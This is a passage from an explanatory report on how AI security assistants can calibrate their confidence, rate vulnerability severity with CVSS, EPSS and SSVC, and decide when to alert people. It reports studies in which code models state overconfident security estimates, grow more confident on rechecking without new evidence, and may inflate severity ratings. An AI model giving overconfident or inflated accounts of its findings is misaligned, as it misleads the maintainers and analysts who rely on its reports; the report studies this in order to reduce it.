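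Finally, a separate checker can supply or correct the figure. The best checker for claims about behaviour is a test, as in the sandbox example. A second model is a weaker checker because it may make the same mistakes as the first. A third option is a statistical correction. If the findings that a model rated 80% proved true only 40% of the time, the tool shows 40%. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess et al., 2025) found that the models tested were poorly calibrated when asked whether code was correct, and that this kind of correction helped. But the correction must be learned from past cases similar to the new ones. A correction learned on company code with many untouched flaws would give much too high a figure for curl.

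### The 2026 study of "false trust"

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, June 2026) compared several of these sources. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 Python programming tasks, each likely to lead a model into a particular security mistake. Each model wrote 12,000 programs, 20 per task at each of six settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

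The researchers ran every program and counted it as secure only if it passed all its functional tests and none of the test attacks succeeded. In a separate request, they asked the model for the probability that its program was secure.

Their main measure was expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and finds the difference in each band between average confidence and the share of programs that were secure. It then averages these differences, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. A perfect score is 0, and a model that is always certain but right only 20% of the time scores 0.8. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison between confidence and results for each band.

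They also measured "false trust", the share of all programs that were insecure even though the model had given them a confidence of 0.8 or more.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that were secure | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Average confidence (calculated from the paper's figures) | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
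| False trust | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |

The false trust figures are easy to misread, and the paper itself wrongly states that about 33% of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs were insecure. The 33.9% is the share of all its programs that were both insecure and rated with high confidence. Only 14% of its programs were secure, so the high-confidence group was at most 33.9 + 14 = 47.9% of the total, and at least 71% of that group was insecure. The minimum is 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen.

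A table elsewhere in the paper gives much lower false trust figures for the same tasks (16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0%), with no explanation for the difference. These would reduce the minimums to 55%, 36% and 59%. On either set of figures, a company that skipped review whenever a model was at least 80% confident would have let through a lot of insecure code.

Part of the measured overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The models had to estimate security "assuming the code passes functional tests", but the scoring counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. Only about 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed, and about 39% of those were secure, so only about 14% of all its programs counted as secure. A model that answered the question perfectly would have given an average estimate of about 39% and been scored as about 25 points overconfident.

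When Siddiq and colleagues looked only at working programs, the calibration error fell by about a third, to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen. They present this as a benefit of running functional tests first, although doing so discards 46–86% of the programs. This score is also fairer because it compares the answers with the question asked, but the error is still large. The researchers recommend asking about function and security separately, which supports asking about each step of a finding separately too.

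The other sources of confidence did no better overall. Token probabilities, which the researchers combined over the whole program, had a calibration error of about 0.8. At the lowest temperature, every insecure program from Gemini got a confidence of at least 0.8, so users could not have spotted any of them by looking for low confidence. These probabilities measure how predictable the code is, so the result does not show how a model's "yes" or "no" to a direct question would perform.

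The paper reports an error of almost zero when confidence is measured by agreement across repeated runs. This was inevitable because the "confidence" was the share of the 20 programs for a task that passed the security tests, so the researchers were comparing test results with themselves. An assistant that does not yet know whether a flaw is real has no such results to average.

The researchers also had the models list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number. At the highest temperatures, this cut GPT-4o-mini's calibration error to about 0.07. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, was 0.12 at the top setting. Lower is better, and answering "12%" for every program, the share that were secure, would have scored 0.11. So the model's probabilities had fallen to about the right level overall, but it had not become better at telling secure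 programs from insecure ones. The method also made Gemini worse at most temperatures, with an error of 0.70 at the lowest temperature.

A model can become more confident in a finding when it checks it again, even without new evidence. In another part of the study, models tried up to three times to repair programs that seemed insecure. Gemini's attempts left the share of secure programs unchanged at 15.5%, but its calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

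The models did even worse when fixing known vulnerabilities in real projects with many files. False trust rose to between 70% and 83%, though many of these patches were broken, and the scoring again counted those as insecure. Among the patches that built, the calibration error was about 0.5 for all three models, only slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's result on the small programs but twice Gemini's.

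The study measured models' confidence that their own code was secure. A security assistant has to judge whether somebody else's code is insecure, and a model could be overconfident about one and not the other. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also small, fast models, well behind the best available in late 2026, so their numbers should not be applied to current assistants. The study is better evidence that a stated probability needs checking against outcomes, and that the model should be asked about the same claim that is scored.

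### What the developers ask of their own models

In their published guidelines for model behavior, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat openness about uncertainty as part of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when it matters and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" with other honest traits such as "truthful" and "forthright".

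The words "nor less" matter for security work. A model falls short of this standard if it is nearly sure of a flaw but writes "this could potentially be an issue", or if it calls a guess "confirmed". The constitution does not cover everything Anthropic builds, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. OpenAI also counted deliberately withholding information as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. By that rule, an assistant could be lying by omission if it knowingly left out that it had never run the code. But explicit instructions from a user or the company deploying the model could override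 the rule, so products built on the model would not necessarily disclose its uncertainty.

OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

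These are statements of intent, and a customer can't infer from them how well a particular model is calibrated. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

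## Rating severity without inflating it

Severity is the harm a flaw could do if it is real, so an assistant can rate it before anyone knows whether the flaw exists. The assistant still needs facts about who could exploit the flaw and what they would gain. Maintainers have often lowered Claude's ratings. A scoring system that spells out each judgment makes it easier to see where they disagree.

### What goes into a CVSS score

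Most published severity scores use CVSS, which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical. The current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) from FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams.

The base score depends on eleven answers. Here they are for the crafted file name, assuming a file written outside the upload folder could replace the service's program code.

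| Metric | What it covers | Only trusted staff can upload | Any customer can upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the internet to touching the machine | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must defeat a built-in protection or obtain a secret | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on other conditions, such as lucky timing | None | None |
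| Privileges required | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | High | Low |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else must do something, such as open a file | None | None |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How much the attacker can read, change or shut down in the vulnerable system | High for all three | High for all three |
| The same three for other systems | Harm that spreads beyond the vulnerable system | None | None |

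FIRST intends the base score to hold for everyone who uses the software. Two further groups of metrics adapt it. The threat group has one metric, which records whether attackers already use the flaw or a proof of concept is public. The environmental group lets an organisation replace any base answer with one that fits its own network, and state how much it depends on the system. Other optional metrics, such as whether an attack could injure people, don't change the score.

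If nobody fills in the threat and environmental metrics, the CVSS calculation assumes that attackers are already using the flaw and that losing the system would be catastrophic. Suppliers usually publish only the base score, so most scores people see include both assumptions. Yet only 3–5% of CVEs have known exploits, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*.

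In the guide's example, a flaw in a network device has a base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 behind a firewall, and to 7.7 with an intrusion prevention system as well. It falls to 0.1 after the organisation has counted all its other protections and found no reported exploit. Few real systems have that many protections, but the example shows how poorly a base score can reflect a flaw's severity at a particular company.

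### Scoring the crafted file name twice

The previous version, 3.1, is still in wide use and simple enough to work through by hand. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, it gives each answer a numerical value. When the harm stays within one system,

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*))

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for a high impact, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other letters stand for attack vector (0.85 for a network attack), attack complexity (0.77 for low), privileges required (0.27 for high, 0.62 for low, 0.85 for none) and user interaction (0.85 for none).

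If the attacker can replace the program code, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87. When only trusted staff can upload, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 ≈ 1.23, which gives a score of 7.2, rated "high". When any customer can upload, 0.62 replaces 0.27, which raises the exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, also rated "high".

But the assistant has not shown that the file could replace any code. If the service can write only to its upload and temporary folders, an attacker could do minor damage to integrity and nothing else.

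| Who can upload | What the file can do | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted staff | Disturb some temporary files | 2.7 (low) | 5.1 (medium) |
| Any customer | Disturb some temporary files | 4.3 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) |
| Trusted staff | Take over the service | 7.2 (high) | 8.6 (high) |
| Any customer | Take over the service | 8.8 (high) | 8.7 (high) |

What the uploaded file can do affects the severity score most. In CVSS 3.1 it changes the score by 4.5 points, while who can upload changes it by 1.6. The gap is wider in version 4.0, which replaces the formula with a table based on experts' rankings. There, the changes are about 3.5 points and 0.1 or 0.2 points. To rate severity accurately, an assistant should therefore find out which folders the service can write to. Who can upload matters more for first deciding whether the flaw is a vulnerability at all.

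The labels "staff" and "customer" also leave out some distinctions that CVSS makes. High privileges mean significant control, such as an administrator has. A clerk whose account can do little besides upload files has low privileges, so the flaw gets the same score as it would for a customer. Staff who can already write anywhere on the server gain nothing from the flaw, so its impact and score are both zero. FIRST generally doesn't count an account as a privilege if attackers can create it themselves. If anyone can register as a customer, the takeover case scores 9.8 in version 3.1 and 9.3 in version 4.0, both critical.

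### Whether attackers will use a flaw, and how soon to fix it

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its model uses about 1,400 signals from sources such as exploit databases and threat intelligence feeds, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security helped build the model and sells support for EPSS. In the company's own tests, reported in *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

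The company also points out that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more means dealing with over half of all published vulnerabilities. EPSS can shorten that list, which helps when an assistant finds that an organisation uses a library with known flaws. It can't help with the crafted file name, because a newly suspected flaw has no CVE record and so no EPSS score. An assistant should report this as "no score available", since a reader could easily take a blank or a zero to mean that attackers aren't interested.

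The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a way to rate the risk to a particular party, such as the supplier of a product or the organisation that runs it. Each party can build its own decision tree. The newest official one belongs to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer the rest (CISA, 2026).

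CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether untrusted people can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control of the software or all the information on the system. For a flaw that isn't on the list, the deadlines are as follows.

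| Untrusted people can reach the system | Attackers can automate it | Deadline if impact is partial | Deadline if impact is total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |

Suppose the crafted file name allows a takeover that attackers can't automate. If only staff can reach the service, the company could wait for the next major upgrade. If customers can reach it over the internet, the deadline is 14 days. Free registration might let attackers automate the attack, which would cut the deadline to three days. Access makes a large difference to the deadline, though it barely changed the CVSS 4.0 score. Exposure depends on the whole system, so a staff-only upload page on a public website would still count as exposed.

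SSVC's deadlines reflect urgency rather than severity. CISA's order binds only federal agencies, but CISA recommends the approach to others, and a company could use the decision tree with its own deadlines.

### Experts disagree with each other and with themselves

Some of the difference between an AI's severity ratings and a person's would exist between any two people. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them later scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68% of these people gave different severity ratings from their first ones, though this doesn't mean that 68% of all ratings changed. Given this inconsistency, there is unlikely to be a single correct score to judge an assistant against.

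The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, compares its own CVSS ratings with those of organisations that issue CVE records. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) covers 40 records, each rated on eight metrics. NVD and VulnCheck agreed on 261 of the 320 ratings (82%), but because each score needs eight ratings, they agreed completely on only four records. The scores calculated from these ratings were higher for NVD on 27 records, lower on eight and the same on five.

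The widest disagreement is over CVE-2026-56372. VulnCheck scores it 3.3 (low), describing a local attack that needs a user's help and causes a partial loss of availability. NVD scores it 9.1 (critical), describing a network attack that needs no help from a user and lets the attacker read everything and shut the system down.

NVD's analysts explained that they changed the ratings to "network" because they lacked information, to no user interaction because they had not identified any, and to high for two impacts because the record listed no limiting factors. They chose the most serious option wherever the short public description lacked detail. VulnCheck may well have known more about the flaw. An assistant that reads only a few files of a large program also lacks detail, and if it fills the gaps the same way, it will rate flaws as more severe when it knows less about them.

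A CVSS score should therefore come with the answers used to calculate it. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector string, a line of abbreviations that records each answer. A maintainer who disagrees with "privileges required: none" can correct that answer, which is quicker than arguing about whether 9.8 feels too high. The string doesn't show which answers were guesses, so an assistant should mark those itself.

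### Why curl does not use CVSS

curl's security team rates flaws low, medium, high or critical without calculating a score. Stenberg's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) argues that CVSS works best when the scorer knows how people use the product and what an attack on it would do. curl runs in so many configurations that nobody knows this. The questions also tend to produce high scores for any program that uses a network, and the scorer has no way to record that a flaw affects only an unusual platform or a handful of users.

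Other people add CVSS scores to curl's records anyway. In late 2024 CISA gave a curl flaw, CVE-2024-11053, a score of 9.1, and news sites reported a critical vulnerability. The curl team had rated it low because it required an unusual set of circumstances. Stenberg asked CISA to reduce the score to 5.3, the medium-severity figure he had got from the CVSS calculator. Within ninety minutes CISA had changed it to 3.4, which is low severity, without explanation.

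Stenberg complains partly because other people have to deal with the consequences of CISA's scoring mistakes. CISA's staff score flaws in all sorts of products, and when they score one too high, worried users write to the maintainers. Some companies also have contracts that require them to deal with any alert above a certain score within a few days.

curl's own method relies on judgment. The team compares a new flaw with recent ones, consults some basic guidelines and decides "from a pure curl point of view", since it can't know how each application uses the library. This probably suits a small team that has worked on the same code for decades. It is less suitable for an assistant that has just arrived, because an outsider can't check an unexplained "medium", and the assistant has not earned the trust that Stenberg's team has. Fixed questions at least force it to state its assumptions. Stenberg's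 proposed remedy is compatible with this. He would like every user or distributor of the software to set its own score for its own use, which is roughly the purpose of the environmental metrics.

### High and not critical

The HTTP/2 flaw that Anthropic's scanner found in September could, at worst, let a malicious server run its own code on the uploader's machine. That is about as bad as a flaw in a transfer program can get, but the curl team rated the flaw high rather than critical.

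The reason was that a successful attack depended on several conditions. The victim had to be uploading to a server the attacker controlled, and the upload had to be about the right size. The attacker also had to know what kind of machine the victim was using and how curl would arrange its memory on that machine, which varies with the operating system, the versions of other libraries and the application using curl. The team thought that success would be extremely difficult outside a laboratory and that an attempt would most likely just crash the program.

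They rated the flaw by what an attacker could realistically achieve, while keeping the worst case in view. They might have rated it medium if they had looked only at the likely crash, and would have rated it critical if they had looked only at the worst outcome. The reproducer in the report showed that the flaw was real, but it had worked under favorable conditions and gave little indication of how often those conditions occur.

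A careful scorer could have reached the same label with CVSS. In version 3.1, a network attack that gives total control and has no preconditions scores 9.8, which is critical. The score falls to 8.1 if the scorer marks the attack complexity as high because so much is outside the attacker's control, and to 7.5 if the scorer also treats the victim's upload as user interaction. Both of those scores are rated high. A scorer who considered only the worst outcome and ignored these conditions would have rated the flaw critical.

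### How ratings become inflated

An assistant can wrongly rate the crafted file name as critical by taking two shortcuts. Suppose only administrators can upload files, they have no other way to write to the server, and the file can only affect a temporary folder. The CVSS 3.1 score is then 2.7. The assistant might assume the flaw lets attackers take over the server because path traversal flaws sometimes do, which raises the score to 7.2. If it also overlooks the login requirement, the score rises to 9.8.

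The first of these mistakes is to rate a bug by its type rather than by what it makes possible. A language model's training data includes many security teaching materials and news reports, which concentrate on the worst examples of each type. The remedy is to ask what this code would let an attacker write, and where. FIRST tells scorers to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker could achieve. By this rule, "an attacker might be able to take over the server" doesn't yet justify three high impact ratings.

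Scorers sometimes leave out preconditions because FIRST's rules for CVSS require them to assume whatever configuration an attack needs. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-10536* (2026) lists a curl flaw from June 2026 with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a "low" rating from Ubuntu, which distributes curl with its operating system. According to curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an application is vulnerable only if it uses one of a few options that are "extremely rarely used", so the critical score applies to hardly any applications. Ubuntu's label isn't a perfect comparison, because FIRST warns that a distributor's priority can reflect other things, such as whether anyone still supports the product.

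This rule makes sense for a supplier who has to warn every customer, including the few with the rare configuration, but not for an assistant that can read the company's code and see whether the option is in use. If the assistant copies the published score without checking, it may report a severity that doesn't apply to the company.

Rewards also encourage inflated ratings. In 2024, curl's bug bounty paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, so a reporter who persuaded the team to raise a rating from low to high could earn nearly ten times as much. An assistant collects no bounty, but its maker can advertise the number of critical flaws it has found. Models may also have learned to inflate severity from public reports by people who hoped to be paid, although nobody seems to have measured this.

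### A procedure for rating severity

The assistant should first list the facts the rating depends on and mark which ones it has checked. For the crafted file name, these are who can upload files, which folders the service can write to, and what those folders contain. If it can't establish one of these facts, and the likely answers would lead to different ratings, it should give a rating for each answer. It should not assume the worst answer without telling the reader.

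It should then describe the outcome it realistically expects and, separately, the worst outcome and what would have to be true for it to happen. For example:

"If this flaw is real and any customer can upload archives, I rate it medium (CVSS 3.1 base score 6.5), because a customer could overwrite other customers' files. The worst case is high (8.8), but it would require the service to have write access to its own program folder, which I couldn't check. If only administrators can upload archives, the two scores are 4.9 (medium) and 7.2 (high)."

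Here the reader can see that write access to the program folder determines whether the rating is medium or high, and that limiting uploads to administrators would change neither label. A single "high" would have hidden this. The reader can also see from the term "base score" that the number leaves out the company's own protections and any information about real attacks.

An assistant should keep its confidence out of the severity rating. If it is 35% sure of a high-severity flaw and calls it "medium" to reflect that doubt, a reader who also sees the 35% would discount the finding twice. If a test then confirmed the flaw, the assistant would have to raise the severity even though the potential harm had not changed.

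A subtler way to count a doubt twice is to let it lower both the confidence and the severity. In the previous section's worked example, the assistant gave a 70% chance that the write crosses a security boundary, and much of the remaining 30% was the possibility that only administrators can upload. If the assistant then lowers the severity because of that possibility, it counts the doubt again. It avoids this by rating severity as if the claim were true. If the claim is "a customer can write outside the upload folder", it should rate the severity of a flaw that customers can exploit.

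Once the owner has rated the flaw, the assistant should normally use that rating, because maintainers know how people use their software and what else protects it. For flaws that Claude finds in other people's code, Anthropic commits in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. The rating also affects when Anthropic publishes details. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are rated high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner.

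Anthropic makes an exception when it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. The target is then seven days, whatever rating the maintainer has given. This is a good model for an assistant, which can cite evidence of an attack as a reason to act sooner without disputing the maintainer's rating.

The assistant's deference should have limits, because owners can be mistaken and a higher rating may mean more work for them. If the assistant has a fact the owner seems not to have considered, such as a second way to reach the code, it should state the fact once and ask whether it changes the rating. It should keep its original rating in the record beside the owner's. Two owners may also have different interests. The maintainers of a library rate a flaw for users in general, while a company that runs the library knows its own setup, so the company's rating should prevail for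 its own purposes.

### Is it safer to rate too high?

Many security people would object that underrating a flaw is the worse mistake, because it can let an attacker in, while overrating one wastes some hours. Attackers also combine minor flaws into serious attacks, and they exploit flaws regardless of their CVSS scores. CISA's decision tree accounts for that last point. A flaw with only partial impact, on a system that outsiders can't reach, can normally wait for the next upgrade if attackers can't automate the attack. If the same flaw is on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the deadline is 14 days.

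AI strengthens the objection. CISA expects AI to shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, and a model that can try thousands of combinations may find chains that a person would miss. But the far-fetched option combinations reported to curl show that it's possible to describe a chain without being able to carry it out.

The objection justifies reporting chains as separate findings. Suppose one flaw lets anybody open an account on an invitation-only service, and another lets any account holder take the service over. On their own they might score 5.3 and 8.8 in CVSS v3.1. Together they let a stranger take over the service, which scores 9.8. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lets analysts score the combination in addition to the separate flaws. The assistant should also state its confidence in the chain, which can't be higher than its confidence in either flaw. Marking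 both flaws critical instead would hide the useful fact that fixing either one breaks the chain.

The assistant should also keep minor findings, because a flaw that seems trivial in January may turn out in March to complete an attack. It should store them in searchable form and rate them again when the code changes, a related flaw turns up or somebody publishes an exploit. A missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm, so the assistant may reasonably interrupt someone about a severe flaw that is unlikely to be real. It can do so without exaggerating the flaw's severity or likelihood.

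The objection can't justify raising ratings in general. If an assistant moves every finding up one step, a minor flaw that will matter later still sits behind all the findings that were ahead of it before. The order changes only at the top, where high and critical flaws now share a label and the reader can't tell which to fix first. Higher ratings also make rules based on scores less useful. More than half of all published vulnerabilities already score 7.0 or above, so a policy of fixing everything "high" soon becomes a policy of fixing nearly everything, which few teams can do.

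The argument also assumes that underrating is common enough to need correcting, but curl's reporters rarely understate a problem. Over the last few years, the curl team could quickly tell that more than 90% of the reports it received were below high severity. Other projects may differ, and a flaw that everyone underrated wouldn't show up in such figures until somebody exploited it. An owner who suspects underrating can have a second person rate a sample of the low-severity findings without seeing the assistant's label.

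## Deciding when to interrupt someone, and writing the message

After estimating how likely a threat is and how much harm it could do, an assistant must decide whether and when to tell someone. A false warning wastes someone's time, while silence about a real threat can do serious harm. An assistant would send far too many alerts if it warned people whenever the expected harm from silence outweighed the expected wasted time.

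### The simple rule

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a warning would have prevented. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The alert is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

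Suppose a false alarm wastes half an hour and a miss leads to 50 hours of repair work. The assistant should then interrupt someone when the probability that the flaw is real is above 0.5 / 50.5, or about 1%. About 99 in 100 alerts right at that threshold are false. They are still justified if only these hours count, because the 99 false alarms waste 49.5 hours and the one true alert saves 50.

Alerts above the threshold are true more often than those at it, so fewer than 99% of all alerts would be false. But when real threats are rare, most findings have a low probability of being real, and many will be just above the threshold. The crafted file name is well above it, with a 36% chance of being a vulnerability before any test.

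### The effect on later alerts

The simple rule applies to each alert on its own, so it leaves out the possibility that a false alarm will also make the reader less likely to act on the next one. The evidence for this among security analysts is weak, as described earlier, but even a small effect would change the threshold a lot.

Suppose the assistant will report ten real threats over the next year, and ignoring any one of them would waste 50 hours. If each false alarm makes the reader one percentage point less likely to act on each of those reports, it wastes another 10 × 0.01 × 50 = 5 hours on average.

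| Drop in response per false alarm | Full cost of a false alarm | Threshold | False alerts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 hours | 1% | 99 in 100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 hour | 2% | 98 in 100 |
| 1 percentage point | 5.5 hours | 10% | 90 in 100 |

Nobody has measured this drop for a security assistant, so the figures are only illustrative. They do show that an assistant can't justify more alerts by treating every threat as a disaster. If each of the ten threats, and the one in question, meant losing 5,000 hours instead of 50, losing the reader's attention would also do a hundred times more harm, and the threshold in the last row would only fall to about 9%. But for a single 5,000-hour threat among ordinary ones, the threshold is 5.5 / 5,005.5, or about 0.1%.

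A threshold that weighs the harm of a needless interruption against the harm of staying silent also needs reliable probabilities. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers unrequested help with coding, writing and everyday tasks. Its threshold matches the simple rule when the user certainly needs help, and rises as the need becomes more doubtful. In one test without the rest of the system, a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of the occasions for help, and 72% of the offers were right. A threshold calculated from the two harms caught only 39%, and 60% of the offers were right. Fu and colleagues attribute this to uncalibrated probabilities. Until somebody has compared an assistant's probabilities with outcomes, it's safer to set the threshold by reviewing a sample of its findings and judging which were worth an alert.

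### Now or tomorrow morning

A finding that passes the threshold deserves someone's attention, but does not necessarily justify interrupting their work. The assistant could usually tell the same person the next morning instead, so the decision depends on how much extra harm waiting would do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises work by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz that treats the timing of alerts this way. The factors are how critical the message is, how long the user would otherwise take to see it, what the user is paying attention to, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

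Here are three invented findings. Assume that an interruption costs half an hour, whether or not the threat is real.

| Finding | Probability | Cost if nobody is told | Extra cost of waiting until morning | Expected saving from interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A login that may use a stolen administrator password | 5% | 1,000 hours | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| The crafted file name, before any test | 36% | 50 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.2 hours |
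| An outdated library in an internal tool | 90% | 4 hours | None | None |

All three flaws are worth reporting, even if a false alarm wastes 5.5 hours. Only the login flaw is worth interrupting someone for, although it is the least likely to be real. The file name flaw has probably been in the code for months, and waiting one more night adds little risk.

### A budget for interruptions

An organisation that can't estimate these costs can instead limit interruptions, for example to three per person per day. The assistant then has to use them for the findings with the largest expected savings. A fourth finding has to wait, even if it would otherwise have justified an alert.

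Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested limits on how many questions AI agents could ask simulated users during customer service tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers measured the burden on the user as the number of questions plus a penalty for those that were hard to read or unnecessary. Limits of one to three questions cut this burden by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task score. Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the burden by only about 16%, so a fixed limit probably works better than such an instruction.

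Some of that reduction was inevitable, because the measure counts questions. The study also tested clarifying questions, not warnings. An agent that can't ask a customer about shoe sizes loses part of a task score, but a security assistant that has used up its budget might fail to report an attack later that day. The agents' budget did not cover questions that company policy required, such as identity checks. A security assistant's budget needs a similar exemption for signs of an attack in progress, and somebody should review how often the assistant uses it.

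An agent with a question budget still has to choose which questions to ask. In the same study, a version that checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%, with little loss of score. It could approve a question, replace it with a better one, or drop it if the answer was already available. A security assistant could likewise check each proposed alert against the risks the company has accepted and the tests it has planned.

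### Five things to do with a finding

| Choice | When it makes sense | For the crafted file name |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | A cheap check could change what the assistant does next | It has not yet run the sandbox test |
| Interrupt now | Waiting would be costly and the reader can do something about it | The logs suggest that somebody is using the flaw |
| Add to a queue | A person should decide, but not immediately | The test succeeded and nothing suggests an attack |
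| Group with related findings | One decision or one fix covers them all | Three other upload forms use the same unpacking code |
| Record silently | The finding is below the threshold | The test failed, leaving a probability of 7% |

An investigation is most useful when its result could move a finding across the reporting threshold. The sandbox test would change the probability from 36% to either 70% or 7%. With a threshold of 10%, the assistant would report the flaw only if the probability rose to 70%, but with a threshold of 1%, it would report the flaw after either result. Fu and colleagues use the same idea to save computation, running a slower round of reasoning only when the first estimate is close to the threshold.

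Checking a warning by machine also takes little time compared with having the reader check it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, puts manual inspection of a warning at 10–20 minutes. Methods that combined language models with conventional code analysis removed 94–98% of the false warnings in the study and kept most of the real ones.

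But some filters also remove real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* tested filters on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Every language model tested threw out some of the real bugs when it made the final decision. A more cautious system, in which the model only prepared the code for a conventional analyser, removed 49–64% of the false alarms and lost none of the bugs. This is another reason to keep unreported findings searchable, along with the assistant's reasons for not reporting them.

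Timing also matters when the assistant delivers its queue. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research showing that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breaks in a person's work. Such a break could come just after a developer finishes a change or at the start of an analyst's shift.

Grouping findings saves effort only if one decision covers the whole group. For example, four upload forms that share a faulty function belong in one message because they need only one fix. Unrelated flaws need separate decisions, even if they are all path traversal. A group should also take the severity of its most serious finding, so that the finding isn't overlooked under a heading like "12 upload issues".

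### Doubtful threats that can't wait

A suspected threat that is probably harmless can justify an immediate interruption if the harm would grow by the hour and the reader can easily stop it. Signs of an attack in progress often meet both conditions. In the Illinois attack described earlier, the intruder had about three and a half hours before an analyst cut the server off. If an analyst can suspend an account in a minute and restore it just as quickly, a 5% chance that someone has stolen its password is enough to justify interrupting them.

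Before interrupting someone, the assistant should run any check that takes only seconds, such as looking for a scheduled security test or a note that the employee is travelling. If the threat is probably harmless, the message should say so. A reader told that the chance of a real threat is about 5% has less reason to distrust the assistant when 19 out of 20 such alerts turn out to be false.

A flaw in code seldom justifies interrupting someone if nobody seems to be exploiting it, even when its severity is critical. An interruption may be justified if attackers are already exploiting the same flaw elsewhere, or if the company is about to release the faulty code, because stopping a release is much easier than recalling it. If the only person who could act can't do anything until the office opens, waking them achieves nothing.

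### What browser warnings show

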